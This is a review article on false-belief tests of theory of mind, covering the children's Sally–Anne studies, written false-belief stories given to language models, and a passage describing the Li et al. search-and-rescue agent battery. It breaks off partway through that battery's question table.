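# False-belief tests for language-model agents: reporting one's own knowledge, others' knowledge, and others' beliefs about oneself

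## The children's false-belief test and what it controls for

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge and belief to oneself and others, and to predict from those states what people will do. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied its development in children largely through the false-belief test. The right answer depends on what someone wrongly believes, so a child who answers according to how things really are will get it wrong. In the best-known version, the Sally–Anne test, a child must predict where a doll will look for a marble that another doll has moved.

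Researchers now give similar tests to AI systems. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop: it receives an observation, then chooses an action or writes a message, and repeats this until the task ends. When several agents share a task, each usually observes only part of what is happening, so a useful message often contains something the recipient has not yet seen. In October 2023, Li and colleagues stopped such agents in the middle of a team mission and asked them what they themselves knew, what a teammate knew, and whether the teammate knew that they knew it. All three questions have forerunners in experiments with children, and developmental psychologists have spent four decades finding ways a child might answer correctly for the wrong reason.

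### The Sally–Anne procedure

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the version of the test with two dolls, Sally and Anne, in *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985). The experimenter first checks that the child can tell which doll is which (the naming question). Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The right answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was in the beginning (the memory question).

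A child can fail the belief question for reasons unrelated to understanding false beliefs. She may have mixed up the dolls and answered for Anne, which the naming question would reveal. She may have forgotten where the marble started, so that she could not name the basket even if she understood Sally's belief. The memory question checks for this. The reality question identifies children who may pass without understanding Sally's mistake. A child who was looking away when Anne moved the marble will think it is still in the basket and point there, just as a child who understood the mistake would. The reality and memory questions also have different right answers, so a child who points to the same place whatever the question will fail one of them.

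These controls don't rule out the possibility that a child hears "Where will Sally look?" as "Where did Sally put it?" The basket is the right answer to both the memory question and the belief question, so that child can answer every question correctly without thinking about what Sally believes. To detect this, the experimenter needs a second story, in which Sally watches the move and the right answer is the box. Psychologists call this a true-belief test, and it turned out to have problems of its own.

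On its own, though, a true-belief story would be a poor test. As Bloom and German (2000) explain, in an argument that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett in 1978, one can often predict what a person will do without considering the person's beliefs. Someone who knows that there is chocolate in the basket may expect a hungry person searching for food to look there simply because the chocolate is there. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who attributed a belief to Sally and a child who merely reported the marble's position would both have pointed to the basket, so the test can distinguish between them only when Sally's belief is false.

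### How old children are when they pass

The Sally–Anne test is a puppet version of an earlier story about a boy called Maxi. He puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, his mother moves it to a drawer, and he comes back to look for it. In *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983), Wimmer and Perner used two such stories with children aged three to nine, and counted a child as passing only if she pointed to the original place both times. According to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three-to-four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explained little of the failure, since only about 20% of the four-to-six-year-olds' errors were accompanied by forgetting where the object had been at first.

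Wimmer and Perner then extended the stories to test whether the children could use the belief they had attributed to the boy. The boy now wants either to tell a friend truthfully where the object is or to trick a rival. Because he is wrong about its location, an honest answer sends the friend to the wrong place, and a lie sends the rival to the right one. Of the children who had correctly predicted where he would search, 85% also got this reversal right, regardless of age.

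Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith had a different question. They wanted to know whether autistic children have a specific difficulty with other people's beliefs, and they tested 61 children in three groups:

| Group | Children | Mean age | Passed the belief question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 27 | about 4½ | 23 (85%) |
| Down syndrome | 14 | about 11 | 12 (86%) |
| Autistic | 20 | about 12 | 4 (20%) |

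The study included children with Down syndrome to rule out general developmental delay as the cause of the autistic children's failures, and their score is fairly convincing evidence against that explanation. Every child in the study answered the reality and memory control questions correctly, so the autistic children who failed the belief question had followed the story and could recall it. The result's implications for autism are more contested, because some autistic children have passed in every later study.

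With groups this small, the exact percentages deserve little weight. For the ages of passing the better source is Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, who pooled 591 experimental conditions from 178 studies. Their main analyses use conditions in which more than 80% of the children answered the control questions correctly (on average 98% did), and 362 of these asked about somebody else's false belief. For those 362 they fitted the share of correct answers, *p*, to age in months:

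ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age

The left-hand side is zero at 44 months, when right and wrong answers are equally likely. By 56 months, the odds of a right answer have nearly tripled and the expected score is about 75%.

In 98% of the conditions the child had two options, so guessing would have produced 50% correct answers. Children of 41 months and younger scored significantly below that, and at 30 months about four answers in five were wrong. These children systematically chose the place where the object really was. Scores are significantly above chance from 48 months.

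Wellman and colleagues also asked whether young children were failing because the test was clumsy. Much of what experimenters vary made no detectable difference, such as whether Maxi was a real person or a doll, whether the task used a change of place or a box with surprising contents, and whether the question was about where Maxi will look or about what he thinks, says or knows. Four changes did help. Children did better if somebody moved the object in order to trick Maxi, if they moved it themselves, if the experimenter explicitly stated or pictured Maxi's belief, or if the chocolate had been eaten or was otherwise gone before the question. The last change had the largest effect, and would raise a score of 50% to 68%. It is also the most instructive, because it removes the real location that the youngest children find so hard to ignore. Even so, the youngest children rose only from below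 chance to about chance. Even with the best combination of changes, the model did not predict that children under 40 months would score reliably above chance.

The age at which children pass also varies by country. At an age when American children would be 50% correct, Australian children would be an estimated 69% correct and Japanese children 40%, although scores rose with age at the same rate everywhere.

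### Ignorance and the access rule

To pass the Sally–Anne test as its designers intended, a child must judge that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Judging only that Sally does not know where the marble is, called ignorance attribution, is weaker because it leaves open whether Sally has any view about where it is. Children manage this weaker judgement sooner. Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner showed in *Ignorance versus False Belief* (1986) that young children could often state correctly that another child did not know something while still getting wrong what that child would think. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), by Wellman and Liu, ranked several tasks by difficulty and likewise placed a question about whether a person knows what is in a closed drawer as easier than the false-belief question.

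The most likely reason is that ignorance is easier to work out than a false belief. The child only has to notice whether the other person saw or heard the information, without working out what that person believes and keeping it separate from what she knows to be true. Three- and four-year-olds are already good at noticing this. They judge that someone knows what is in a container if he has looked inside or been told, and that he doesn't know if neither has happened. The shortcut that produces these answers is the access rule: a person knows something if he saw it or was told it, and otherwise he doesn't.

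This is a sensible rule of thumb, and it may be enough for a plain question about who knows what, but a child can also use it to pass a false-belief test. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* sets out the steps. Maxi was out of the room when the chocolate was moved, so he does not know where it is. People who do not know where something is look in the wrong place. There are only two places, and the wrong one is the cupboard. The child therefore points to the cupboard without attributing to Maxi the belief that his chocolate is there.

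Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, hold that most children between about four and six pass by concluding that the character will get it wrong, without attributing a belief to him. Their simplest evidence comes from a story with three boxes. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one stays empty. A child who attributes a belief to Maxi should choose blue every time, while a child who has concluded only that he will get it wrong could choose blue or red. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that young children chose blue half the time and red the other half. Nearly all the conditions in the meta-analysis offered only two options, so its data cannot show how many children passed without attributing a belief.

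The second piece of evidence comes from true-belief stories, and it is an odd one. Children who have just learned to pass false-belief tests begin to fail versions in which Maxi saw everything and should simply go to the right place. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* describes how the access account deals with this. If Maxi watches the move but then leaves and returns, his return makes the child treat the scene as a new one. Maxi cannot see the chocolate now, therefore he does not know where it is, therefore he will go wrong. The three ways of answering then yield different patterns:

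| Story | Child attributes a belief | Child reports reality | Child uses the access rule and expects error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, Maxi misses the move | original box | new box | original box |
| Three boxes, Maxi misses the move | original box | new box | original box or unused box |
| Two boxes, Maxi sees the move, leaves and returns | new box | new box | original box |

The top row is the classic test, and it separates only the middle column from the other two. Wimmer and Perner's stories about the friend and the rival also help less than one might hope. They counted it as correct to say that the character would misdirect his friend and give the truth away to his rival, but someone who fails at whatever he attempts would do the same.

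Most developmental psychologists have not accepted this account of four-year-olds. On the standard view, children of that age do understand belief, but the question in the true-belief story misleads them. An adult asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when Maxi and the child have both seen where it went, and the answer is so obvious that the child may well suspect a trick. When Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) removed such difficulties from the task, the failures disappeared, and they concluded that the earlier failures had been false negatives. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) obtained the same result in a follow-up. The access account is also vague, since nobody has settled what counts as losing access. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* raises the question of whether a blink or a brief turn of the head would be enough. This vagueness makes it possible to fit the account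 to many results after the fact.

*More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a 2026 article by Fabricius, continues the debate, restating it as a disagreement about whether children under six or seven have any concept of belief. The standard account seems stronger on the true-belief stories. But the oddness of the questions does not obviously explain the even split over three boxes, which Fabricius's own group found. Whichever side is right about children, a test that uses only a two-place false-belief story cannot distinguish belief attribution from the access rule. Adding a third place or a matching true-belief story can at least begin to separate them.

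### Questions about one's own mind

In another version of the false-belief test, the mistaken person is the child herself. Gopnik and Astington (1988) used this version extensively, and their experiments supplied 42 of the 591 conditions in the meta-analysis, more than any other report. The experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child answers "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube, shows her that it contains pencils, closes it again, and asks what she had thought was inside when she first saw it. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", about a minute after saying "Smarties" aloud. Bloom and German class this task with the ordinary false-belief tests, as one in which the child attributes the false belief to herself. A later experiment adapts the task for language models that play a code game, Decrypto.

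Children do not find their own past beliefs easier to report than another person's beliefs. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions about the child's own belief with 118 closely matched conditions about another person's and found no significant difference. At the younger ages, performance was virtually identical. This counts against the idea that children first observe their own beliefs directly and then project them onto other people. A correct answer about the child's own past belief is still ambiguous, because a child who says "Smarties" may be recalling what she believed or only what she said.

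The Smarties question concerns a belief the child no longer holds. Whether children can tell what they know now is a separate question, closer to the first one Li and colleagues asked their agents. In *Escape from Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested this with 92 children aged three to seven by putting an object in a box. Some children saw which object went in. Others saw nothing and had no idea what it could be. In the third condition, children saw two objects and knew that one of them would go into the box, but could not see which. Even three-year-olds judged their own knowledge correctly in the first two conditions. In the third, only children older than five did, and the younger ones tended to claim knowledge they did not have.

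A correct "I don't know" from a child who has seen nothing is weak evidence that she can monitor her own knowledge. She may be going by whether any answer comes to mind, which works well when she has seen everything or nothing but misleads her when she has only partial information, such as having seen two candidates.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The remaining question, whether a teammate knows that one knows, resembles an earlier one that Perner and Wimmer put to five-to-ten-year-olds in *"John Thinks That Mary Thinks That…" Attribution of Second-Order Beliefs* (1985). In their story, John and Mary are in the park together and see an ice-cream van. After they separate, the van moves to the church. Each hears about the move separately, and John does not find out that Mary has heard. The children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for her ice cream.

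The right answer is the park, which the story makes hard to reach by accident. A child who reports the van's real location says the church, and so does a child who works out only Mary's belief, because Mary also believes the van is there. A child can reach the right answer by working out John's mistaken belief about what Mary thinks. But a child can also reach it by applying the access rule twice. John did not see anyone tell Mary, so he takes her to be ignorant, and ignorant people go to the wrong place. Because the story has only two places, the second-order test has the same weakness as the first-order test.

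Psychologists number these judgements by order, but they don't all count the same way. Developmental psychologists usually count only the mental states that the child attributes. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard" contains one and is first-order, while "John thinks Mary thinks the van is in the park" contains two and is second-order. On this count, Li and colleagues' question about what a teammate knows is first-order, and their question about whether the teammate knows that the agent knows is second-order. Other researchers also count the thinker's own state, which makes the Maxi story second-order ("I believe that Maxi thinks…"), the ice-cream story third-order, and a report of one's own knowledge first-order. Two papers can therefore report "second-order" results for tasks of quite different difficulty.

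Children usually pass second-order stories at around six, about two years after first-order ones. The gap appears even without a second character. Experimenters have told children the ordinary Maxi story, then asked what Maxi will say if someone asks him where his chocolate is, and what he will say if someone asks him whether he knows where it is. The second question is second-order because it depends on what Maxi believes about his own knowledge. He thinks he knows, so he will say yes. Some children answer the first question correctly and the second wrongly. The access rule does not help them, because it yields only that Maxi does not know, which is true but is not what Maxi would say.

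## Written false-belief stories given to language models

Language models take in text, so researchers adapted the Sally–Anne test for them by replacing the dolls with a written story. The model reads the story, then answers a question or completes a sentence. The test is therefore partly a test of reading comprehension, because the model has to work out from the wording who was in the room and what each person could see. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) name ToMi, a 2019 dataset with first- and second-order questions, as the early template for later collections of such stories.

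*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) contains a typical story. John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John shuts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box, closes it and goes to work. John comes home wanting to play with the cat. The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session. The first, "The cat jumps out of the…", tests whether the model has followed the story, and the correct answer is "box". The second, "John will look for the cat in the…", tests first-order belief, and the correct answer is "basket". In 1,000 completions of each sentence, GPT-4 answered the first correctly every time and the second 99.4% of the time.

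Kosinski asked only first-order questions. A second-order question about the same story would be "Where does Mark think John will look?" The right answer is again the basket, so a model could get it right by repeating its answer about John. The story needs an extra event to make the two answers differ. For example, John could watch the move through a window without Mark noticing. John would then look in the box, but Mark would still expect him to look in the basket.

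### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted the first version of his study in February 2023. It used forty tasks. Twenty were like the cat story, and in the other twenty a character finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. In the March version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 95% of the tasks, and Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

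These early scores came from false-belief stories alone, which a model can pass by always expecting the character to be wrong. Kosinski's reviewers asked for changes, and during 2023 he rewrote the tasks and gave each false-belief story three true-belief controls. In the cat story, the controls are as follows:

- John watches Mark move the cat, then leaves and comes back.
- John misses the move, but Mark phones to tell him about it and John believes him.
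- While John is out, Mark takes the cat from the basket, plays with it and puts it back.

The control in which Mark puts the cat back is the most useful for detecting whether a model relies on the access rule. John saw none of what Mark did, so a model using the rule will predict that he wrongly chooses the box, when he will correctly go to the basket. Some children who have just begun to pass false-belief tests fail stories like the control in which John watches, leaves and returns.

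Kosinski also wrote a reversed version of all four stories, with the box and basket swapped. That made eight stories per task, each with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to get credit for the task.

| Model | March 2023 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002, January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003, November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
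| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | not tested | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

The 2024 *PNAS* article reports the same scores of 20%, 20% and 75%. Kosinski traced davinci-003's drop to two changes. Rewriting the stories to remove unintended clues lowered its score from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it from 60% to 20%. Most of its early success therefore did not depend on telling a mistaken character from an informed one. GPT-4 did much better, solving 90% of the label tasks and 60% of the cat-story tasks.

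All-or-nothing scoring over sixteen questions magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model that answered 98% of questions correctly would solve roughly three tasks in four, and one that answered 90% correctly would solve roughly one in five. The scoring also makes Kosinski's comparison with children hard to interpret. He equated GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, citing the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, but the children in those studies did not have to answer sixteen questions correctly to pass. The fitted curve in the meta-analysis also reaches 75% well before age six.

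### Ullman's transparent containers

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied to the first version within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took one story of each kind that GPT-3.5 had passed and made small changes that should reverse the answer or at least remove the reason for the original one.

In one altered version of the story, the basket becomes a glass chest and the box is made of transparent plastic. John puts the cat in the chest and leaves, Mark moves the cat to the box, and John comes back. John didn't see the move, so he believes the cat is in the chest until he returns and sees it in the clear box, and he will then go to the box. A model that tracks what John has seen should easily get this right, but one that has only learned the pattern that people look for things where they left them will answer "chest".

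GPT-3.5 gave a 94% probability to "chest" as the place where John thinks the cat is, and 90% as the place where he will look. The error persisted when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, which addresses the objection that John could head for the chest before noticing the box. A stronger objection is that the story still ended with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This is true, since he didn't see the cat being moved, but it nudges a reader towards thinking he is mistaken.

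Ullman's other alterations do not all depend on vision, and GPT-3.5 failed every one of them:

| Original story | What Ullman changed | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate" | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| | Sam, who finds the bag, cannot read | 98% |
| | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes him | 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
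| Cat moved from basket to box | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| | The question is about Mark, who moved it | 99% |

The answers could also change for reasons unrelated to the story. Ullman told GPT-3.5 that Sam was delighted to have found the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating. The model correctly favoured popcorn. Ullman had reported the opposite in an earlier draft, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

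### What a failure on an altered story means

Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answered a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then failed completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say it had learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning the procedure.

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, and that a handful of chosen failures cannot show how often a model fails. He also thought GPT-3.5 might have failed because it didn't grasp what "transparent" implies, just as a child can miss a question on an intelligence test because she has never heard the word "regatta".

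Later results for GPT-3.5 supported Ullman. Its score fell to 20% under Kosinski's own controls, which included a phone call much like Ullman's. GPT-4 passed most of those controls but still did badly with transparent containers. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) systematically made the containers in the label stories transparent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% correctly.

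In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tried to find which step was going wrong. In their stories, for example, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They then spelled out one missing inference at a time and sampled twenty answers for each story.

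| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks, and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

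These results count against Kosinski's suggestion about the word "transparent", because explaining that anyone can see inside made no difference. Stating that she looks at the container helped somewhat, and stating that she recognises its contents helped GPT-4 greatly. The last two rows rule out some simpler explanations. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label did little, so the improvement did not come merely from putting more text between the label and the question. Mentioning some mental act involving the contents produced only part of the improvement in GPT-4.

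GPT-4 could therefore usually work out what the character wanted once the text stated what she had recognised. It had trouble inferring what she recognised from a description of the scene. Whether that counts as lacking theory of mind depends on how the term is defined, and Pi and colleagues consider the step from looking to recognising arguably a crucial part of it. The sentence that helped most also comes close to giving the answer away. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4 was only matching familiar wording, because the expanded stories were no closer to the standard test than the ones it failed.

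People also make mistakes on these stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found people and language models at ceiling on ordinary false-belief stories, with only five of 51 people making a single error. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that the human participants also did worse on the altered stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people. Ullman had called his changes trivial, but he and his co-authors now accept that an altered story can add demands, such as physical reasoning or more details to keep in mind, and that researchers should measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

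Hu and colleagues also think that much of the disagreement is about two different questions, whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the first question, while the altered stories are meant to probe the second. A model could match people's answers without computing them the same way, much as a lookup table can give correct products without multiplying.

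### What a success on a familiar story means

The Sally–Anne test is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, so language models' training data almost certainly includes many descriptions of it. Shapira and colleagues describe an error by ChatGPT that they attribute to this exposure. In their story, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly predicted that Natalie would look in box A when she was out of the room during the move, but it answered incorrectly when she stayed and watched, which should be the easier case.

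Kosinski argued that his stories were new and that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered solution to the controls and reversals. This is a persuasive argument against verbatim recall, but a less persuasive one against a general tendency to predict that characters hold false beliefs. His own control scores suggest that the older models had this tendency.

Public tests also lose value over time. Ullman declined to provide a systematic generator of altered stories because developers could train on its output, and he said his paper was probably already making later research harder. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away". When a company keeps updating a closed model, published failures can become training examples, and the model then passes those items without handling new ones any differently. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models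 whose weights stay fixed.

More recent models still show signs of the habit. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi. Several of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting answered 97% of false-belief questions correctly but only 49% of true-belief ones. Between low and high effort, the smaller o3-mini's false-belief score rose from 63% to 99.5%, while its true-belief score fell from 66% to 28.5%. Its average was 64% at both settings, which hides the change. However, o1's true-belief score rose with effort. A high false-belief score alone is weak evidence that a model can tell when somebody is mistaken.

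### Models of 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now out of date. De Haan and colleagues gave three first-order and three second-order Sally–Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The only error was Grok's, on a second-order story. Claude also made no errors with its reasoning switched off. Some models identified the stories in their reasoning as a classic false-belief test, which is a good reason to pay more attention to less familiar items.

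De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories modeled on Ullman's alterations. The models solved most of them, including the ones about labels, but nearly every model still failed two kinds. In the first, the containers in the moved-object story are transparent. In the second, the object lies on top of things instead of inside them. In one story of the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude identified "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view when he came back.

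De Haan and colleagues believe that these items require a mental picture of the scene, which people form effortlessly but models have to derive in words. Claude's explanation fits that account, but it fits a learned Sally–Anne pattern just as well, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two with only one story for each alteration. More broadly, they think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they were already capable of finding, but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

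*CogToM* is a much larger test, with 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task, from false belief to sarcasm and hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models as multiple-choice questions with four options. Models of the Llama 2 generation, from 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. On kinds of task that earlier benchmarks already contained, average accuracy per question clustered between 90% and 100%, so those older tests can hardly distinguish strong models any more. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on second-order false-belief questions than on first-order ones.

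The models are weak where the transparent-container results would suggest. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master late, but 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests the link between what a person has seen and what they know. Most children can do this early. On tasks about what another person perceives, the median score across models was about 20%, slightly below chance.

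The exact figures in *CogToM* are uncertain. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenes, and the researchers revised or discarded items where its answers differed from the human annotators', which may have raised GPT-5.1's score. But the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

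### What a story leaves out

The narrator of a false-belief story makes the reader's task easier by reporting the move that John missed, mentioning that he was away, and leaving out nearly everything else. Hu and colleagues point out that someone watching a real scene has to choose what to attend to, whereas every detail in a written description seems to be there for a reason. A language-model agent on a team also has to pick out what matters. Its record of the task mixes useful observations with routine ones, and it may have to recall that a teammate was in another room several rounds ago, even though this did not seem important at the time.

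The reader of the cat story also knows where the cat is throughout, so only John is mistaken. An agent may itself have missed the move, and it then has to consider that a teammate may know better.

A model's answer also has no effect on the story. John will look in the basket whatever the model replies, but an agent that sends a message changes what its teammates know and must account for this in its next decision. Models that perform similarly on stories may differ more when they have to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points above the human participants, 32 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43 above Claude Opus 4.1.

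Finally, the model reading a story is not a character in it, so the model can be asked what Mark thinks John believes, but not what either of them believes about the model. In a team, an agent needs to know whether a teammate realises that the agent has already inspected a bomb, so that it can decide whether the inspection is worth sending a message to report.

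## The search-and-rescue battery: task, questions and scoring

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) built a text game in which three language-model agents work as a team to find and defuse bombs in a set of rooms. After an agent acts, the experimenters ask it who knows about the result. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a search-and-rescue setting to study how people make such judgements (Li, Zheng and colleagues, *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*).

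### The game

The agents are Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. The five rooms are numbered 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and an agent can move only between rooms that share a hallway. In the map printed with the prompt, Room 0 connects to every other room, and hallways also join Rooms 5 and 6, Rooms 6 and 8, and Rooms 3 and 8. The rooms contain five bombs. At the start, the agents do not know where the bombs are or how to defuse them.

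Two of the five bombs have one phase, two have two and one has three, which makes nine phases in all. Each phase is red, green or blue. To defuse a bomb, the team must apply a wire cutter of the right colour to each phase in the right order. Each phase is worth 10 points, so the maximum score is 90.

Each agent holds two wire cutters. Alpha has red and green, Bravo has green and blue, and Charlie has blue and red. Since these cover every pair of colours, there is always an agent who can defuse a one-phase or two-phase bomb alone, and only a bomb with all three colours needs two agents. But the agent that finds a bomb often lacks the right cutters, and then it has to tell a teammate where the bomb is and which colours it needs.

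The agents take turns. On each turn, an agent moves to an adjacent room, inspects a bomb in its current room to learn the sequence, or applies one of its cutters. It can also write a message, which goes to both teammates because the game has no private channel. The game ends when the team has defused all the bombs, 30 rounds have passed, or the agents are stuck repeating themselves.

A rule-based program connects the language models to the game. It fills in sentence templates to describe the situation to each agent, then searches the agent's reply for keywords such as "Inspect Bomb" to find the chosen action. If the rules forbid the action, the program sends back an error message with the reason.

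Li and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from March 2023, both long since replaced: gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which they call ChatGPT, and gpt-4-0314. All three agents on a team ran on the same model. They planned to test each model with and without an explicit belief state, a written summary that the agent keeps up to date, but they report no results for ChatGPT with a belief state. They ran three games with each of the other three combinations. They randomised the starting positions, hallways, bomb locations and sequences, and set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their wording.

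The paper's appendices contain the prompt, the error messages and every question template, and a footnote names the code repository, romanlee6/multi_LLM_comm. The paper itself quotes only a few of the agents' answers and has no log of the questions. It does not give the number of questions at each level or explain how the experimenters chose which template to use and which teammate to ask about.

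### What each agent sees and remembers

On its turn, an agent reads the round number, the team's score, feedback on its last action, the contents of its own room, its teammates' locations and any messages. It does not see its teammates' actions or their results. Li and colleagues warn each agent in the prompt that teammates will not know about its action and the consequences "unless you explicitly communicate". They designed the game this way so that the agents would have to reason about what the others had missed.

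The list of locations and the score in the observation reveal more than this warning suggests. Anyone in a room can see what it contains, so when Charlie reads that Alpha is in Room 5, Charlie can work out that Alpha has seen what is there. When the score rises, every agent can tell that someone has made progress on a bomb, even if nobody has mentioned it. The paper is unclear about when points are awarded. In the main text, the team earns a bomb's points once it has defused the bomb, but in the agents' prompt, each use of a tool is worth 10 points. Under the second rule, rises in the score would reveal every phase.

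The text given to the model contains only the rules of the game and the previous two rounds, up to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose Charlie visited Room 5 in round 3 and the experimenters ask Alpha in round 8 whether Charlie knows what is in it. Alpha's two-round history doesn't mention the visit, so a wrong answer could result from either bad reasoning about Charlie or the missing information. The Sally–Anne test has a memory question to separate these two explanations, but the battery has no equivalent.

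### The explicit belief state

The explicit belief state is meant to compensate for this short memory. After each observation, the experimenters prompt the agent to rewrite a summary of what it believes. The new summary stays in the agent's history, and the agent reads it when choosing its next action. For example, after inspecting Bomb 1, Alpha changed the bomb's sequence in its summary from unknown to red, and the entry remained until Alpha had a reason to change it.

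The agents start from a completed example, which shows them the format:

| Field | Entry at the start of the game |
|---|---|
| Role | The agent's own name |
| Round and team score | Round 1, score 0 |
| Observation | In Room 0 with both teammates and Bomb 1 |
| Teammate locations | All three agents in Room 0 |
| Room connectivity | Which rooms share a hallway |
| Bomb intel | Bomb 1 is in Room 0, sequence unknown; no details on the other four |
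| Tool inventory | The two cutters each agent holds |
| Action options | The phrases for moving, inspecting, cutting and sending a message |

The agents get no rules for updating the summary and have to rely on the model's common sense. Li and colleagues took the idea for the summary from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

Anyone rebuilding the experiment should generate the prompt and the starting summary from the same map, because the printed versions disagree. The summary leaves out the hallway between Rooms 3 and 8, so an agent relying on the summary would not know that it could walk from Room 3 to Room 8. The summary also has no line for Room 6.

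No field records what a teammate knows. The summary lists where the teammates are now, but not where they have been or what anyone has told them. Alpha could add a note that Charlie has already seen Bomb 3, but the format doesn't require one. The belief state therefore helps most directly with questions about the agent's own knowledge. The agent can answer "Do you know the sequence of bomb 2?" by looking at the line for Bomb 2, but to answer the same question about Charlie, it still has to reconstruct what Charlie saw and heard.

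### The twelve questions

Each question is about a consequence of the action an agent has just taken. It can be a change in the game, such as a defused bomb, or a change in what someone knows, such as Alpha learning what is in Room 5. Li and colleagues modelled the questions on the Sally–Anne test because the acting agent knows the outcome and a teammate may not.

The questions cover four themes, each with an introspection question (about the agent's own knowledge), a first-order question and a second-order question. In the table, P stands for a player, R for a room and B for a bomb.

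| Theme | Introspection: "Do you know…" | First-order: "Does player P know…" | Second-order: "is player P aware of the fact that…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room contents | "the current contents of room R?" | "the current contents of room R?" | "you know the current contents of room R?" |
| Changed bomb state | "the state and remaining sequence of bomb B has been changed?" | "the state and remaining sequence of bomb B has been changed?" | "you have changed the state and remaining sequence of bomb B?" |
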